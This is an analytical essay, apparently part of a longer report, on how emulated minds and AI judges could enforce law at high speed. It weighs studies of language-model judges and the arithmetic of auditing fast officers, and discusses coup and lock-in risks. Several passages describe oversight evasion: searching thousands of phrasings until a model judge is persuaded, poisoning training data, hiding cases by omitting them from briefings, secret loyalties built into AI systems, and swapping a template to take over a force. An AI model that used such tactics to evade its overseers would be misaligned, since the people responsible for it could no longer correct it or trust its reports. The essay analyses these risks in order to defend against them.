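A software judge could remove that wait. It would read the parties' filings and records, settle the facts, choose and apply the relevant rules, write its reasons, and send the order to whoever controls the money or hardware. A language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, might do all this in five minutes. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 would experience that as about three and a half days, much faster than any human court seems to a human, so the doubt is about the quality of the rulings.

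Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, have run two of the best-known tests of software judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they repeated an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges, this time using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The judges and the model decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial. The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students in the earlier experiment behaved like the model. Changing the instructions did not make the model decide more like a judge.

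Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared 61 federal judges with GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the test case, a driver had injured a friend he was driving, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each side was, and whether the court had to apply a precise rule or a looser standard. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

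How good that is depends on what judges are for. If judges should apply the rules as written, GPT-5 did far better than the professionals. But *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes a passage in which Posner and Saran suggest that judges' departures from rules may be a strength, so a model that decides like a student may be worse than a judge. Some of the judges' "errors" may also be reasonable disagreements about how to apply a loose standard. Posner argued in a lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon.

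Consistent sentencing would matter a great deal to emulations, because identical copies could compare the sentences they received. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less.

Other results are much less encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72 percent for factual correctness and less than 40 percent for legal reasoning. One examiner said an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When the researchers had another model grade the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human ones. Newer models would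 probably score higher, but the exam required long written rulings, which are closer to a judge's work than choosing between two outcomes.

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that their answers changed with the phrasing of the question, the method of extracting an answer, and the choice of model. This is compatible with the consistency found in sentencing tests, because those tests used fixed cases while Choi varied the wording.

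In an enforcement system, sensitivity to wording is worse than ordinary error because offenders can search for wording that works. Suppose one in a thousand phrasings of a bad argument persuades the software. An emulation with its own copy of the model could try 5,000 phrasings in a few hours of calendar time and would have about a 99 percent chance of finding one that works. A court could keep its model secret, restate every filing in neutral words, or ask several different models, but none of these would be foolproof. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* described research by Google scientists in which as little as $60 spent on expired web domains could plant false material in a model's training data.

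The two Chicago experiments also gave the model settled facts. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to justify its conclusions properly. GPT-5's result is some evidence against the claim about legal skills, at least for narrow questions, but the claim about fact-finding remains largely untested. Hosts could supply signed logs of what each emulation did, which might make some fact-finding easier, but a log of a transfer wouldn't show whether the owner had agreed to it under threat.

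### If the software caught every offence

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that accurate triggers and reliable judges would bring dangers of their own. Officials today detect only some offences because they have limited time and attention. AI agents working at superhuman speed could achieve what Kolt calls "perfect enforcement", finding and punishing nearly all offences, including the most trivial.

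Penalties that made sense under patchy enforcement would then become oppressive. If a driver has a 1 in 500 chance of a $200 fine each time they speed, the expected cost is 40 cents. If cameras catch every instance, it is $200. A legislature could cut the fine to 40 cents and leave the average driver no worse off, but human legislators might need two years to pass the change. Meanwhile, an emulation at *s* = 1,000 that broke a minor rule once per subjective week would incur about 140 penalties a day.

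Kolt's second worry is about bad laws. People often resist an unjust law by openly breaking it, and perfect enforcement would make such resistance impossible to sustain. It could also block lawful reform by punishing challengers before a court had heard their case. This worry is more serious for fast minds, because if a court took a year to rule on an unjust law, a protester emulated at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as a thousand years.

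Kolt's third argument is that perfect enforcement gives great power to whoever runs it. A company could direct its agents to ignore breaches that suit its business, and an authoritarian government could use them to suppress dissent. If people lost control of the agents, the agents might decide which laws to enforce. He adds that agents that help make rules would also be subject to them, and so would have an incentive to write lenient ones.

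The usual reply is that a legislature could build forgiveness into the software, with warnings for first offences, penalties that shrink as detection improves, and an automatic stay for anyone who challenges the law itself. Those features would address the first two worries fairly well but do little about the third, because whoever controls the software could switch them off. Outsiders would also need a way to check the rulings, which is a problem with any fast enforcer, human or not.

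Even honest operators might all make the same mistake. Kolt expects most legal agents to run on a handful of underlying models, so one model's bias could affect drafting, policing and judging at once. Human judges differ, which is unfair to the parties but means that some judge will usually reject a mistaken reading of the law. That took years in the Netherlands, and it might never happen if all the judges ran on a single model.

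Automation works best on routine, well-defined decisions, so Sandberg warns that governments may come to favour those over slow ones that need judgment. The likely result is a narrower government that makes opaque decisions few people accept as legitimate. Philosophers call this "algocracy". Legitimacy may matter more for emulations than for humans, because it is one of the few motives for obeying the law that court delays do not directly weaken.

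### Whether human judges still set the pace

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human judges, lawyers and clients limits how much AI can speed up the law, unless people give up their part in it. When legal work gets cheaper, people tend to do more of it. Digital documents made companies' files easier to search, but lawyers used the growing number of files to impose costs on their opponents. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's prediction that AI will increase the volume of American litigation two- to fivefold. Moving all the money spent on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent.

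Emulations would overwhelm human courts much sooner. Americans file roughly one civil case in state courts per 20 people per year. A million emulations at *s* = 1,000 would live a billion subjective years in each calendar year. At the American rate, they would file 50 million cases in that time, about three times as many as state courts now receive. If human judges spent one hour on each case, the work would take about 29,000 full-time judges. If software settled 99 percent of the cases, about 290 judges could hear the rest.

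Curl and colleagues call their belief in human involvement a normative position, so the limit is a choice about who should judge, and a society of fast minds might choose differently. They favour AI arbitration as a parallel track if both sides freely agree to it. Emulations could write such an agreement into their contracts. That would cover many commercial disputes, but not theft or assault, where the victim never agreed to anything. Curl and colleagues also warn that overloaded courts already lower their standards. Some American states run "judgeless courtrooms" for debt cases, and more than 70 percent of people sued for debt lose by default because they don't respond.

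Software could also make the law develop faster. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) considers the range of settlements that both sides of a dispute would accept. If they agree about the odds at trial, that range is as wide as their combined legal costs. When AI lowers those costs, the range shrinks, more disputes go to trial, and courts get more chances to change precedent. AI could also help people write fuller contracts, which would prevent some disputes, so he expects the clearest speed-up in areas such as accident law, where the parties have no contract. The law took decades to adjust to railways, and he thinks it might adjust to driverless cars in "a decade or less". Courts might cancel out the speed-up by raising their fees.

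Even a decade is 10,000 subjective years at *s* = 1,000, so fast minds would want software to make precedents as well as apply them. Kolt warns that rules made that quickly could change before people knew what they were. A new rule every eighteen hours would suit an emulation at that speed, but a biological person bound by the same law could find that it had changed overnight.

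## Could emulated police and judges enforce the law on other emulations?

Many doubts about software judges concern skills that experienced human judges already have, such as finding facts, telling whether a witness is honest, and applying a loose standard sensibly. An emulation of such a judge would keep those skills and could run as fast as the defendants. Emulated detectives and inspectors could likewise keep pace with fast offenders. Shulman's 2010 paper and Hanson's *The Age of Em* give the fullest accounts of this idea. Both rest on argument, and the trial times and staffing levels below are calculated.

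### A police force made from one person

Shulman thinks copies of one template, the saved state of a single emulation, could fill a police force, a bureaucracy and an army. Engineers would first run copies through long psychological tests and staged situations, and watch the software itself, to learn what the emulation wants and where its loyalties lie. If they were satisfied, a government could start as many copies as it needed, and each would begin work with the motives the engineers had examined.

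Copies would change as they gained experience, so Shulman also proposes resets, in which the operator ends each copy after a short period of work and starts a fresh one from the template. This requires officers who accept being ended, and Shulman thinks some would. Some people believe that they survive as long as their psychology continues, so that ending one copy while another carries on is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others would give up their lives for a cause, as some soldiers do. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey is weak evidence of what people would accept, because the question was hypothetical. Hanson also expects emulations to accept such endings, and to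 see a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember.

Resets would erase what emulated police had learned. If a case file takes 40 hours to read and the operator resets the detective every 160 hours, the detective spends a quarter of its time reading. Resetting every 1,000 hours cuts that to 4 percent, but gives the detective's values six weeks to change. For long jobs in general, Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot once the worker has learned the material, then starting copies from it for short pieces of work. Those copies would not know what the others had found, so they would have to leave written notes.

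Templates would also go out of date. At *s* = 1,000, a template saved in January would be a thousand subjective years behind the people it policed by the following January. It would not know their customs or newest frauds. The government would have to retrain and retest it many times a year, and the template's loyalties could shift with each update.

### What an emulated court could find out

In the *Rules* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects law to matter even more to emulations than to humans. When competition is fierce and enforcement is weak, people who fake success beat people who earn it, so everyone else has a strong reason to want good courts. He also thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which would give courts a new kind of witness.

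Suppose an emulation that manages money moves a client's savings into its own account, and says it believed the client had agreed. A court could run a copy saved just before the transfer and ask what the client had said. That copy would not know what happened afterwards, but it would have the same motives as the defendant, might guess why a judge was asking, and could lie. If the defendant decided to move the money after the copy was saved, the copy would know nothing about the decision. A legal system that protects people from being forced to testify against themselves would also have to decide whether the copy is a witness or the defendant.

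Hanson thinks shallow mind-reading could help courts detect lies, pain and intent. One emulation would set parts of its brain to the same state as the matching parts of another's, and so share some of what the other was feeling or thinking at that moment. This would not reveal memories the other was not thinking about, so a court might learn more by using it while questioning the archived copy.

Emulated judges would be easier to test for bias than human ones. A court could start two copies of a judge and give them the same file with one detail changed, such as the defendant's lineage. If their sentences differed over several hundred such pairs, the judge would be biased, even if it did not know it. Researchers who test human judges have to compare different people, because a judge who hears the same case again may remember the first hearing.

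Hanson proposes that police use "spurs", copies made for one short task, much like the forgetful inspectors that Bostrom and Shulman suggest. The police would start a copy of an officer inside a sealed computer that can send out only one answer. The spur would read the suspect's private data, report whether it had found a crime, and end. If it reported a crime, a court would still have to open the relevant data, because a defendant cannot contest a verdict without seeing the evidence. The search would also be only as fair as the spur's instructions about what counts as a crime.

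Some offenders would no longer exist by the time a court heard the case. Hanson expects lineages, which he calls clans, to share finances and legal liability. If a copy stole something and ended an hour later, the victim could then sue its lineage. The lineage would outlive the copy and have money to lose, so it would have reason to watch its members. But members who did nothing wrong would have to pay for those who did.

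### Six months' work in an afternoon

A case that needs six months of continuous work, or about 4,380 hours, takes 4.4 hours of calendar time at *s* = 1,000, 44 hours at *s* = 100 and about 18 days at *s* = 10. At any of these speeds, a defendant who runs as fast as the court experiences six months, which is shorter than a typical American felony case feels to a human defendant. If the judge works twelve hours in each subjective day, as Hanson expects of most emulations, the case takes 8.8 hours at *s* = 1,000.

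Copying the investigator could shorten the case further. If a hundred copies could share nine-tenths of the work, the case would take 29 minutes. Emergency orders would be quicker still. An emulated judge would take 2.4 seconds to read a filing that takes a human judge forty minutes. A suspect running at the same speed as the emulated judge would have forty minutes of its own time to act, instead of the four weeks it would have with a human judge.

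Emulated judges would also clear the backlog that would overwhelm human courts. Six of them, working without a break at *s* = 1,000, could do the work of the 29,000 human judges in the earlier example.

Emulated courts would still have to wait for biological people. If the court needs a human witness who can only come tomorrow, the case takes 28 hours and the defendant waits an extra 2.7 years. If the loser can appeal to a human supreme court that takes ten months, the case is back to eight centuries. Emulated courts would therefore help only if their orders took effect at once, with any human appeal coming afterwards. The human judges would then usually review something that had already happened.

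### How many officers, and how fast they must run

Shulman suggests that a government could have one officer for every other resident. Because hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, a force with one officer for every *n* residents needs

(officer's speed ÷ residents' speed) ÷ *n*

as much computing as the residents do. The table applies this to a million residents at *s* = 1,000, with officers at the same speed. The power figures use the lower of the earlier estimates, 700 kilowatts for each mind at that speed on a common AI chip.

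| Officers | Number needed | Share of all running hardware | Power on current chips | One-hour check of each resident, in subjective time | In calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per resident | 1,000,000 | 50% | 700 gigawatts | continuous | continuous |
| One per 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 7 gigawatts | every 4 days | every 6 minutes |
| One per 500 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 1.4 gigawatts | every 3 weeks | every 30 minutes |

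The residents alone would use 700 gigawatts of electricity, more than the United States uses on average, so a city like this could exist only with far more efficient computing. Greater efficiency would not change the police's share of the hardware.

One emulated officer per 500 residents is equivalent to about one human officer per 120 residents. By comparison, the United States has about one police officer for every 400 people. Each of those officers works around 40 hours of a 168-hour week. An emulated officer who is always on duty, with fresh copies replacing tired ones, does the work of about four.

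A force of that size could probably deal with most crimes that leave traces. The stolen minds in the earlier example could double 71 times before a human judge signed an emergency order, but only about three times with a check every three subjective weeks. One officer per resident would catch them sooner but would use half of all hardware. Shulman and Hanson both expect competition to push wages down towards the cost of hardware, so most residents could not pay for an officer. A country that imposed the cost anyway would fall behind its rivals.

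A government could not save money by running officers slowly. If an officer at *s* = 100 needs one subjective hour to read an alarm and respond, a suspect at *s* = 1,000 has ten subjective hours to act. A human officer who needs an hour gives the same suspect 42 subjective days. Ten officers at *s* = 100 could read as many old records in the same time as one at *s* = 1,000, but they would use the same computing and ten times the memory, and none could question the suspect at a natural pace or keep up in a pursuit.

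The officers would have to run as fast as the fastest residents. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at different speeds, each about eight times the next, so an offender might rent time in a faster cluster. With one officer per 500 residents, running the police at ten times the residents' speed would take only about 2 percent as much computing as the residents use. But by Hanson's rule, minds at *s* = 10,000 have to be within 1.5 kilometres of each other to converse naturally, so the officers would need hardware in every district. It would take less hardware to make it illegal to run faster than the police. That cap would slow very few people, unlike a cap at human speed, which would slow almost everyone.

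### Inspectors inside a rival country

Shulman also applies his idea to treaties. Suppose two countries, each with a government staffed by a different lineage, agree not to build a dangerous technology. Neither government would trust the other's word, and ordinary inspectors might be spies. He proposes placing inspection teams in both countries, each with copies from both lineages. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and both lineages would check the data it feeds them. Each inspector would have its own way to warn the world of a breach. Messages would be public, and short enough to leave no room for codes.

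The operators would reset the inspectors regularly, erasing whatever they had learned about the host's defences. A country could then open its most sensitive sites without showing a rival how to attack them. To hide a breach that the inspectors had seen, the country would have to corrupt both lineages of inspectors or block their warning.

The weakest point is probably the hardware, because the host country supplies the chips and electricity. If its engineers could alter the chips, they could deceive the program and everyone inside it. Inspectors could check only sites they knew about, and resets would erase what they had learned about how cheaters hide things, unless someone retrained the template. Because any inspector could raise the alarm, one lineage could also invent a breach as a pretext for war. The other lineage's copies could deny it in public, and the rest of the world would have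 to decide whom to believe.

### Who writes the law and who chooses the officers

Emulated police and courts would do much to solve the problems of detecting violations, holding hearings and issuing orders quickly, but they would not change the laws they enforce. Gaps would still open while a human legislature worked on a statute, and the police would promptly enforce laws that no longer made sense. Judges could fill some of the gaps through precedent, but unelected judges would then be writing much of the law.

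Whoever approves a template for an emulated force would appoint all its officers at once. Human governments appoint police and judges one at a time, so a bad choice usually affects one court or one district. Shulman writes that copying officers from a template could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he discussed the same problem with police and soldiers run by AI. He argues that a coup now needs many people to go along with it, and some of them refuse. Automated forces would remove that obstacle, so protection would have to depend on what the machines will and won't do. He wants rival factions to audit the machines' motives together and approve them by a large supermajority, much as American election supervisors must include members of both parties. He thinks the machines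 should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them to obey. He accepts that this would require a great deal of foresight and political agreement, and that human institutions resist such changes.

The same procedure could work for emulations. A legislature could, for example, require two-thirds of its members to approve each template and let the opposition pick half of the templates. But templates at *s* = 1,000 would need retraining many times a year, and a human legislature would have to hold a supermajority vote each time. If it approved a method of retraining instead, it would no longer know exactly whom it had appointed.

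Lineages would also make it harder to appoint impartial officers and judges. Hanson expects lineages to be more effective political coalitions than families, and favouritism within them to be a worse problem than nepotism is today. In *Rules*, he interprets several features of human law as attempts to keep coalition politics out of the courtroom, including the bans on hearsay and on inferring guilt from statistics about a group. He thinks emulations may need stronger versions of these rules. The ban on group statistics would be especially hard to defend, because if one copy of a person steals, another copy made the day before is more likely to steal than a stranger is. A rule barring officers and judges from cases involving their own lineage would be easier to apply, but it would rule out a police force drawn from a single lineage.

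A force that never changed could also leave later voters stuck with the first legislature's choice. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an institution in which an advanced AI enforces a constitution, with copies of it stored in several places and the original reloaded as a check. The paper lists this institution, without much confidence that anyone will build it, among the developments that could fix the future's course early. Templates of emulated people would allow the same kind of enforcement, and voters could not undo it if the officers kept to the values of their first template and could stop any attempt to replace it.

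### Whether loyalty survives at scale

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an October 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that successful organisms, species and human organisations often have strong shared values on a small scale, as in a team or firm, and much weaker ones on a large scale, as in a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values tend to drift apart, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of effort. He also argues that shared values do not guarantee coordination, which depends on many other things.

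The pattern holds for groups whose members began as different people. A human police force grows by recruiting strangers, so its members' values vary more as it expands, whereas a force of copies grows without adding anyone new. If each copy's values drift at random after it starts, the difference between two officers depends on how long they have been running. On average, two officers in a force of a million would be as alike as two in a force of ten that had run for the same time. Resetting the copies keeps that difference small.

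The size of the force matters more for rare failures. A force of 10,000 at *s* = 1,000, reset every subjective day, would work ten million shifts per calendar day. If one shift in a million produced an officer who turned against its orders, there would be about ten such officers a day, although each would be reset within about 86 seconds of calendar time.

Identical values would also not prevent every conflict. Two copies that each want to be promoted could end up competing for the same position, so Shulman's force needs an original who cares more about the shared aim than about any one copy's future. Even officers who agreed completely about the law could ruin each other's investigations if they didn't know they were watching the same suspect.

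Hanson's objection about adaptation is harder to answer. If a government keeps only one central version and ends every copy soon after it starts, the force learns slowly. Copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned into one mind, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A detective who handles murders and one who traces stolen computing time need different training, which may take subjective years and could change their values. A large force would probably need dozens of templates, each with its own tests. The amount of testing would then depend on the number of specialities rather than the number of officers, so it would take far less work than vetting every recruit.

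Hanson also suspects that human minds are already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is a good argument against altering an emulation's mind, but a weaker one against choosing a template carefully, because a government could search millions of people for one who is already unusually honest and capable.

He concedes part of the point in a note added to the post. Where many workers do a similar range of tasks, he expects them all to be copies of the same intensely trained emulation, which he thinks would help them coordinate somewhat better. He sees no reason for this to extend much further. A city's police force seems to fit his description, since thousands of officers do similar work, so he and Shulman may disagree very little about it. They disagree much more about a world government, where the tasks are varied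 and the founding lineages would distrust one another.

Hanson thinks emulations could instead get most of the gains Shulman describes from property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree on what resources the copy would receive and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. But he adds that emulations would still need someone to enforce their property rights, partly to stop other lineages from enslaving them. An economy run on contracts would therefore need fast police too, and someone would still have to decide whose copies to appoint.

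## Who could check enforcers that run too fast for humans to watch?

Police fast enough to catch fast offenders would also be too fast for human courts to discipline. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Appointing more guards only raises the same question about them, a problem called the regress of guardians. Most of the probabilities below are only illustrations.

### What the overseers would read

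The force in the earlier example has 2,000 officers for a million residents, all running at *s* = 1,000, so the officers do two million days of work in one calendar day. If each writes one page per working day, the human overseers receive two million pages every day, and at 300 pages a day it would take about 6,700 people to read them. A minister would get a short briefing instead, written by the officers. They could hide an embarrassing case without lying, by leaving it out, and a minister who had never heard of the case would not notice.

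Overseers could read some original files instead of relying on briefings. If emulated judges issued a million rulings a day, human auditors could re-examine 5,000 of them at random, or 0.5 percent. At an hour per ruling, this would take 625 auditors working eight-hour days. If 1 percent of rulings were bad, the auditors would catch about 50 a day, enough to tell whether the courts were getting better or worse.

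Such an audit is nearly useless against someone who needs only a few corrupt rulings. If ten corrupt rulings a day target one politician's bank accounts and allies, the chance that auditors read none of them on a given day is 0.995<sup>10</sup>, or about 95 percent. If the corruption continues every day, the auditors have an even chance of finding an example after two weeks, which is 38 years for minds running at *s* = 1,000. To have a 95 percent chance on the first day, more than 32,000 auditors would have to read 26 percent of all rulings. These figures assume that auditors recognise corruption when they read it. If they recognise only one case in five, they need ten weeks for an even chance.

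Auditors would do better to choose rulings by what is at stake. Perhaps 2,000 of the million rulings concern elections, criminal charges against officials, or control of the police's own hardware. Humans could read them all and spend the remaining hours on a random sample. Auditors would have to sort the rulings using facts that outsiders can check, such as the names of the parties, because a corrupt judge would label a political case as a parking dispute.

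They could also have two rivals explain each file. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested something similar in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they could not see, while two language models that could see it argued for opposite answers. The people were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. That is encouraging, but each question had a known answer, and the debaters had no shared secret to protect, whereas two officers of the same lineage might have one.

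### One flaw in every officer

In a force of 2,000 different people, each might have a 1 percent chance of falling for a particular deception. About 20 would fall for it, and the others could arrest them. In a force of 2,000 identical copies, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody falls for it and a 1 percent chance that everybody does, leaving nobody to make the arrests. The average number deceived is the same in both forces. This is the extreme case, because real copies would differ a little after seeing different things that day, but frequent resets would keep a force close to it.

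Ordinary software already fails this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which would be 54 days for an emulated mind running at *s* = 1,000. Many of the computers still had to be repaired by hand.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let attackers experiment on one mind until they had perfected a manipulation, then use it on every other copy. Someone who stole an officer's template could privately test a bribe or a threat on copies thousands of times before trying it on an officer on duty.

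### Whoever picks the template

Whoever approves the template appoints every officer at once, so whether the officers uphold a liberal constitution or the permanent tyranny Shulman warns about would depend on whom the founders copied and what they told the copies to do. The system of officers, resets and inspections might be the same in either case.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study the equivalent danger from AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup now needs. A head of government could staff the security forces with AI systems openly loyal to him. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a system, which might pass it on to later systems it helps build. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves.

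Each of these has a counterpart among emulations. A president could choose a devoted follower as the template. A candidate could hide an allegiance, though testers could look for one by tempting thousands of its copies in staged situations. If serving officers helped retrain and test later templates, one disloyal template could shape its successors. A ruler with police running at *s* = 1,000 would also have an enormous advantage over opponents living at human speed.

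Resetting officers would make a takeover faster. If the operator restarts every officer from the template once per subjective day, a plotter who swaps the template file replaces the whole force within 86 seconds of real time. Bostrom and Shulman note that replacing digital minds leaves the hardware intact, so the attacker gains productive assets that an ordinary war might have destroyed.

Humans could do some useful checking because there would be few templates. Software can compute a short code, or fingerprint, from any file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An overseer could compare fingerprints to confirm that each shift began from the template the legislature had approved, but this would not show that the template was honest.

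A legislature could draw a template at random from all the candidates who had passed the tests. A plotter would then have to corrupt much of the pool, and the public would need to verify only the pool and the draw. Venetian nobles also used chance when they elected their head of state, alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made it hard for any family to fix the result.

Humans would still be judging minds that might understand the tests better than they did. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem for rival states that want to build a shared AI to enforce a treaty. They suggest that the less skilled state build the AI and the more skilled one inspect it, because the less skilled state may miss a hidden flaw in an AI the other built. Biological overseers would usually be the less skilled side. But with emulation, unlike with AI, they could nominate someone to be emulated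 whose conduct they had watched through decades of ordinary life.

### What a reset destroys

Resetting officers would take away some of a police force's skill, and it would also deprive overseers of testimony. If a commander orders an officer to plant evidence and a human investigator hears a rumour the next day, about a thousand later copies of that officer will have served by then, and none will know about the order. An honest force would have no witnesses either, so the investigator could not tell from their absence whether the rumour was true.

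Forgetting would also help anyone trying to corrupt an officer. If one attempt in a thousand works and the officer forgets each one overnight, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At one attempt per subjective day and *s* = 1,000, they take one calendar day. An officer who remembered the first few attempts would have reported them.

The natural remedy is to save each copy before ending it, but storage could be a problem. At one petabyte per mind, 2,000 officers reset once per subjective day would produce two billion terabytes per calendar day. To save space, an archive could store only the changes from each shift, or complete copies of a random sample of officers.

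A saved officer would be an unusually good witness, because a court could run it at human speed and question it face to face. The officer would remember the commander's order as if it had come that morning. The court would need to verify that the copy was the one that had worked the shift, which it could do if someone outside the police had recorded the copy's digital fingerprint at the time. The court would also have to decide what it owed the witness after waking it, since ending the witness a second time might be hard to justify.

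### Whose side the officers would be on

Without resets, an officer at *s* = 1,000 would live among fast residents for a thousand years in one calendar year, and would meet a human supervisor only once every 19 of those years if the meetings were weekly. Human regulators who deal with the same firms for a decade sometimes adopt the firms' point of view. Imperial China tried to prevent something similar among its magistrates by barring them from serving in their home provinces and moving them every few years. Resets would go further, because every officer would start each morning as a newcomer.

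Resets might also preserve an attachment to biological people. An officer copied from a mother would begin each shift with fresh memories of her children, who live at human speed. But after several subjective centuries of retraining, the template's memories of them might mean little to it.

Common interests are harder to remove than sympathy. If a human legislature capped speeds or taxed running time, fast officers would be enforcing the law against their own kind, and every fast force would have the same reason to be lax. Human overseers should therefore independently check the enforcement of any law on which fast and slow people have opposing interests. For a speed cap, they could compare the number of prosecutions with their own readings of electricity and memory use.

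### A tyranny that never needs an heir

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asks whether totalitarian states fall because of inherent weaknesses or bad luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that how long such a state lasts depends mainly on succession. While free countries exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to outside ideas, which weaken their faith in the system, or fall behind its rivals. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem.

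A ruler could solve much of the problem of checking such enforcers by keeping saved copies of himself, or of a loyal police force, as a template that age and travel would not change. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) observe that earlier societies could preserve ideas only by teaching them or writing them down, whereas emulation could preserve whole human minds. They think extremely stable institutions could then pursue any of a wide variety of values, good or bad.

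Copied officers would weaken resistance as well. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk, identifies outside competition, resistance at home and failed succession as the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes. A state with one officer for every other resident would leave little room for resistance, so outside competition might be the only force left. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a force made from one template would innovate slowly, which is a reason to expect rivals to overtake such a state. But a world government would have no rivals, so stagnation would not threaten its rulers.

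According to Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance at 5 percent that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 percent. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's figure is about half a percent per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Both are guesses, and neither is specifically about emulations. A regime that is brief by the calendar could still be terrible for fast subjects. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for about four years, which would feel like four thousand years at *s* = 1,000.

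Caplan's warning applies to some of the remedies too. He thinks that uniting the world against a catastrophe could be more dangerous than the catastrophe. Shulman says that his joint inspection teams, with members from rival lineages, could grow into a single authority over the whole world. Shulman sees that as a possible escape from competition so fierce that it strips minds of everything humans value, but Caplan would probably consider it the most dangerous step of all. They disagree about whether rivalry between states does more to erode human values or to protect people from their governments. History supports Caplan fairly well, since outside pressure helped to bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but neither had to compete with states whose workers could copy themselves.

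### Several forces that watch one another

Rulers have long kept rival armed forces so that no single force can overthrow them. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coup attempts were more likely to fail against governments that had done this, but that creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Dictators use the method too, so it protects whoever is in power.

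The obvious design for emulations is several forces from different lineages, each free to inspect the others. If three lineages each have an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1 percent. But a shared cause could corrupt all three at once, such as a flaw in the chips they all run on or a testing company that one faction had bought. The table shows the effect of a shared cause with a 5 percent chance.

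| Lineages | All corrupt, if independent | All corrupt, with the shared cause | At least one corrupt, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

Adding lineages can't reduce the risk below 5 percent if that is the chance of a shared cause making them all fail. Two lineages with a 1 percent chance of shared failure would be safer, at about 2 percent total risk, than five lineages with a 5 percent chance. A government would soon reduce the risk more by spending on separate chip suppliers and separate testers than on another lineage.

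Independent checkers are hard to get. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote software to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some problems were hard for everyone. Different lineages of emulated minds would have different personalities, but they would all run fast and have the same reasons to resent rules made by slower minds.

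More lineages also make it more likely that at least one is corrupt, which matters if any of them can act alone. A sensible rule would let one lineage raise an alarm but require two to make an arrest. With three independent lineages, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.8 percent. Humans would have to verify that the forces were separate, with different originals, hosts and funders. They could also count the complaints that forces made against one another, because forces that found nothing wrong in a subjective century of inspections would probably be colluding.

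### Records and informers

All these checks need records that the police cannot secretly rewrite. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint, a code computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Anyone who holds a recent fingerprint can detect the change. The American company Surety has printed such a code in the *New York Times* every week since the 1990s, and nobody can retrieve all the printed copies.

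A week between printed codes is far too long for emulations. At *s* = 1,000, corrupt officers would have 19 years of their own time to rewrite the latest entries before the next code was printed. If several outside organisations each received a fingerprint every second, the officers would have about 17 minutes.

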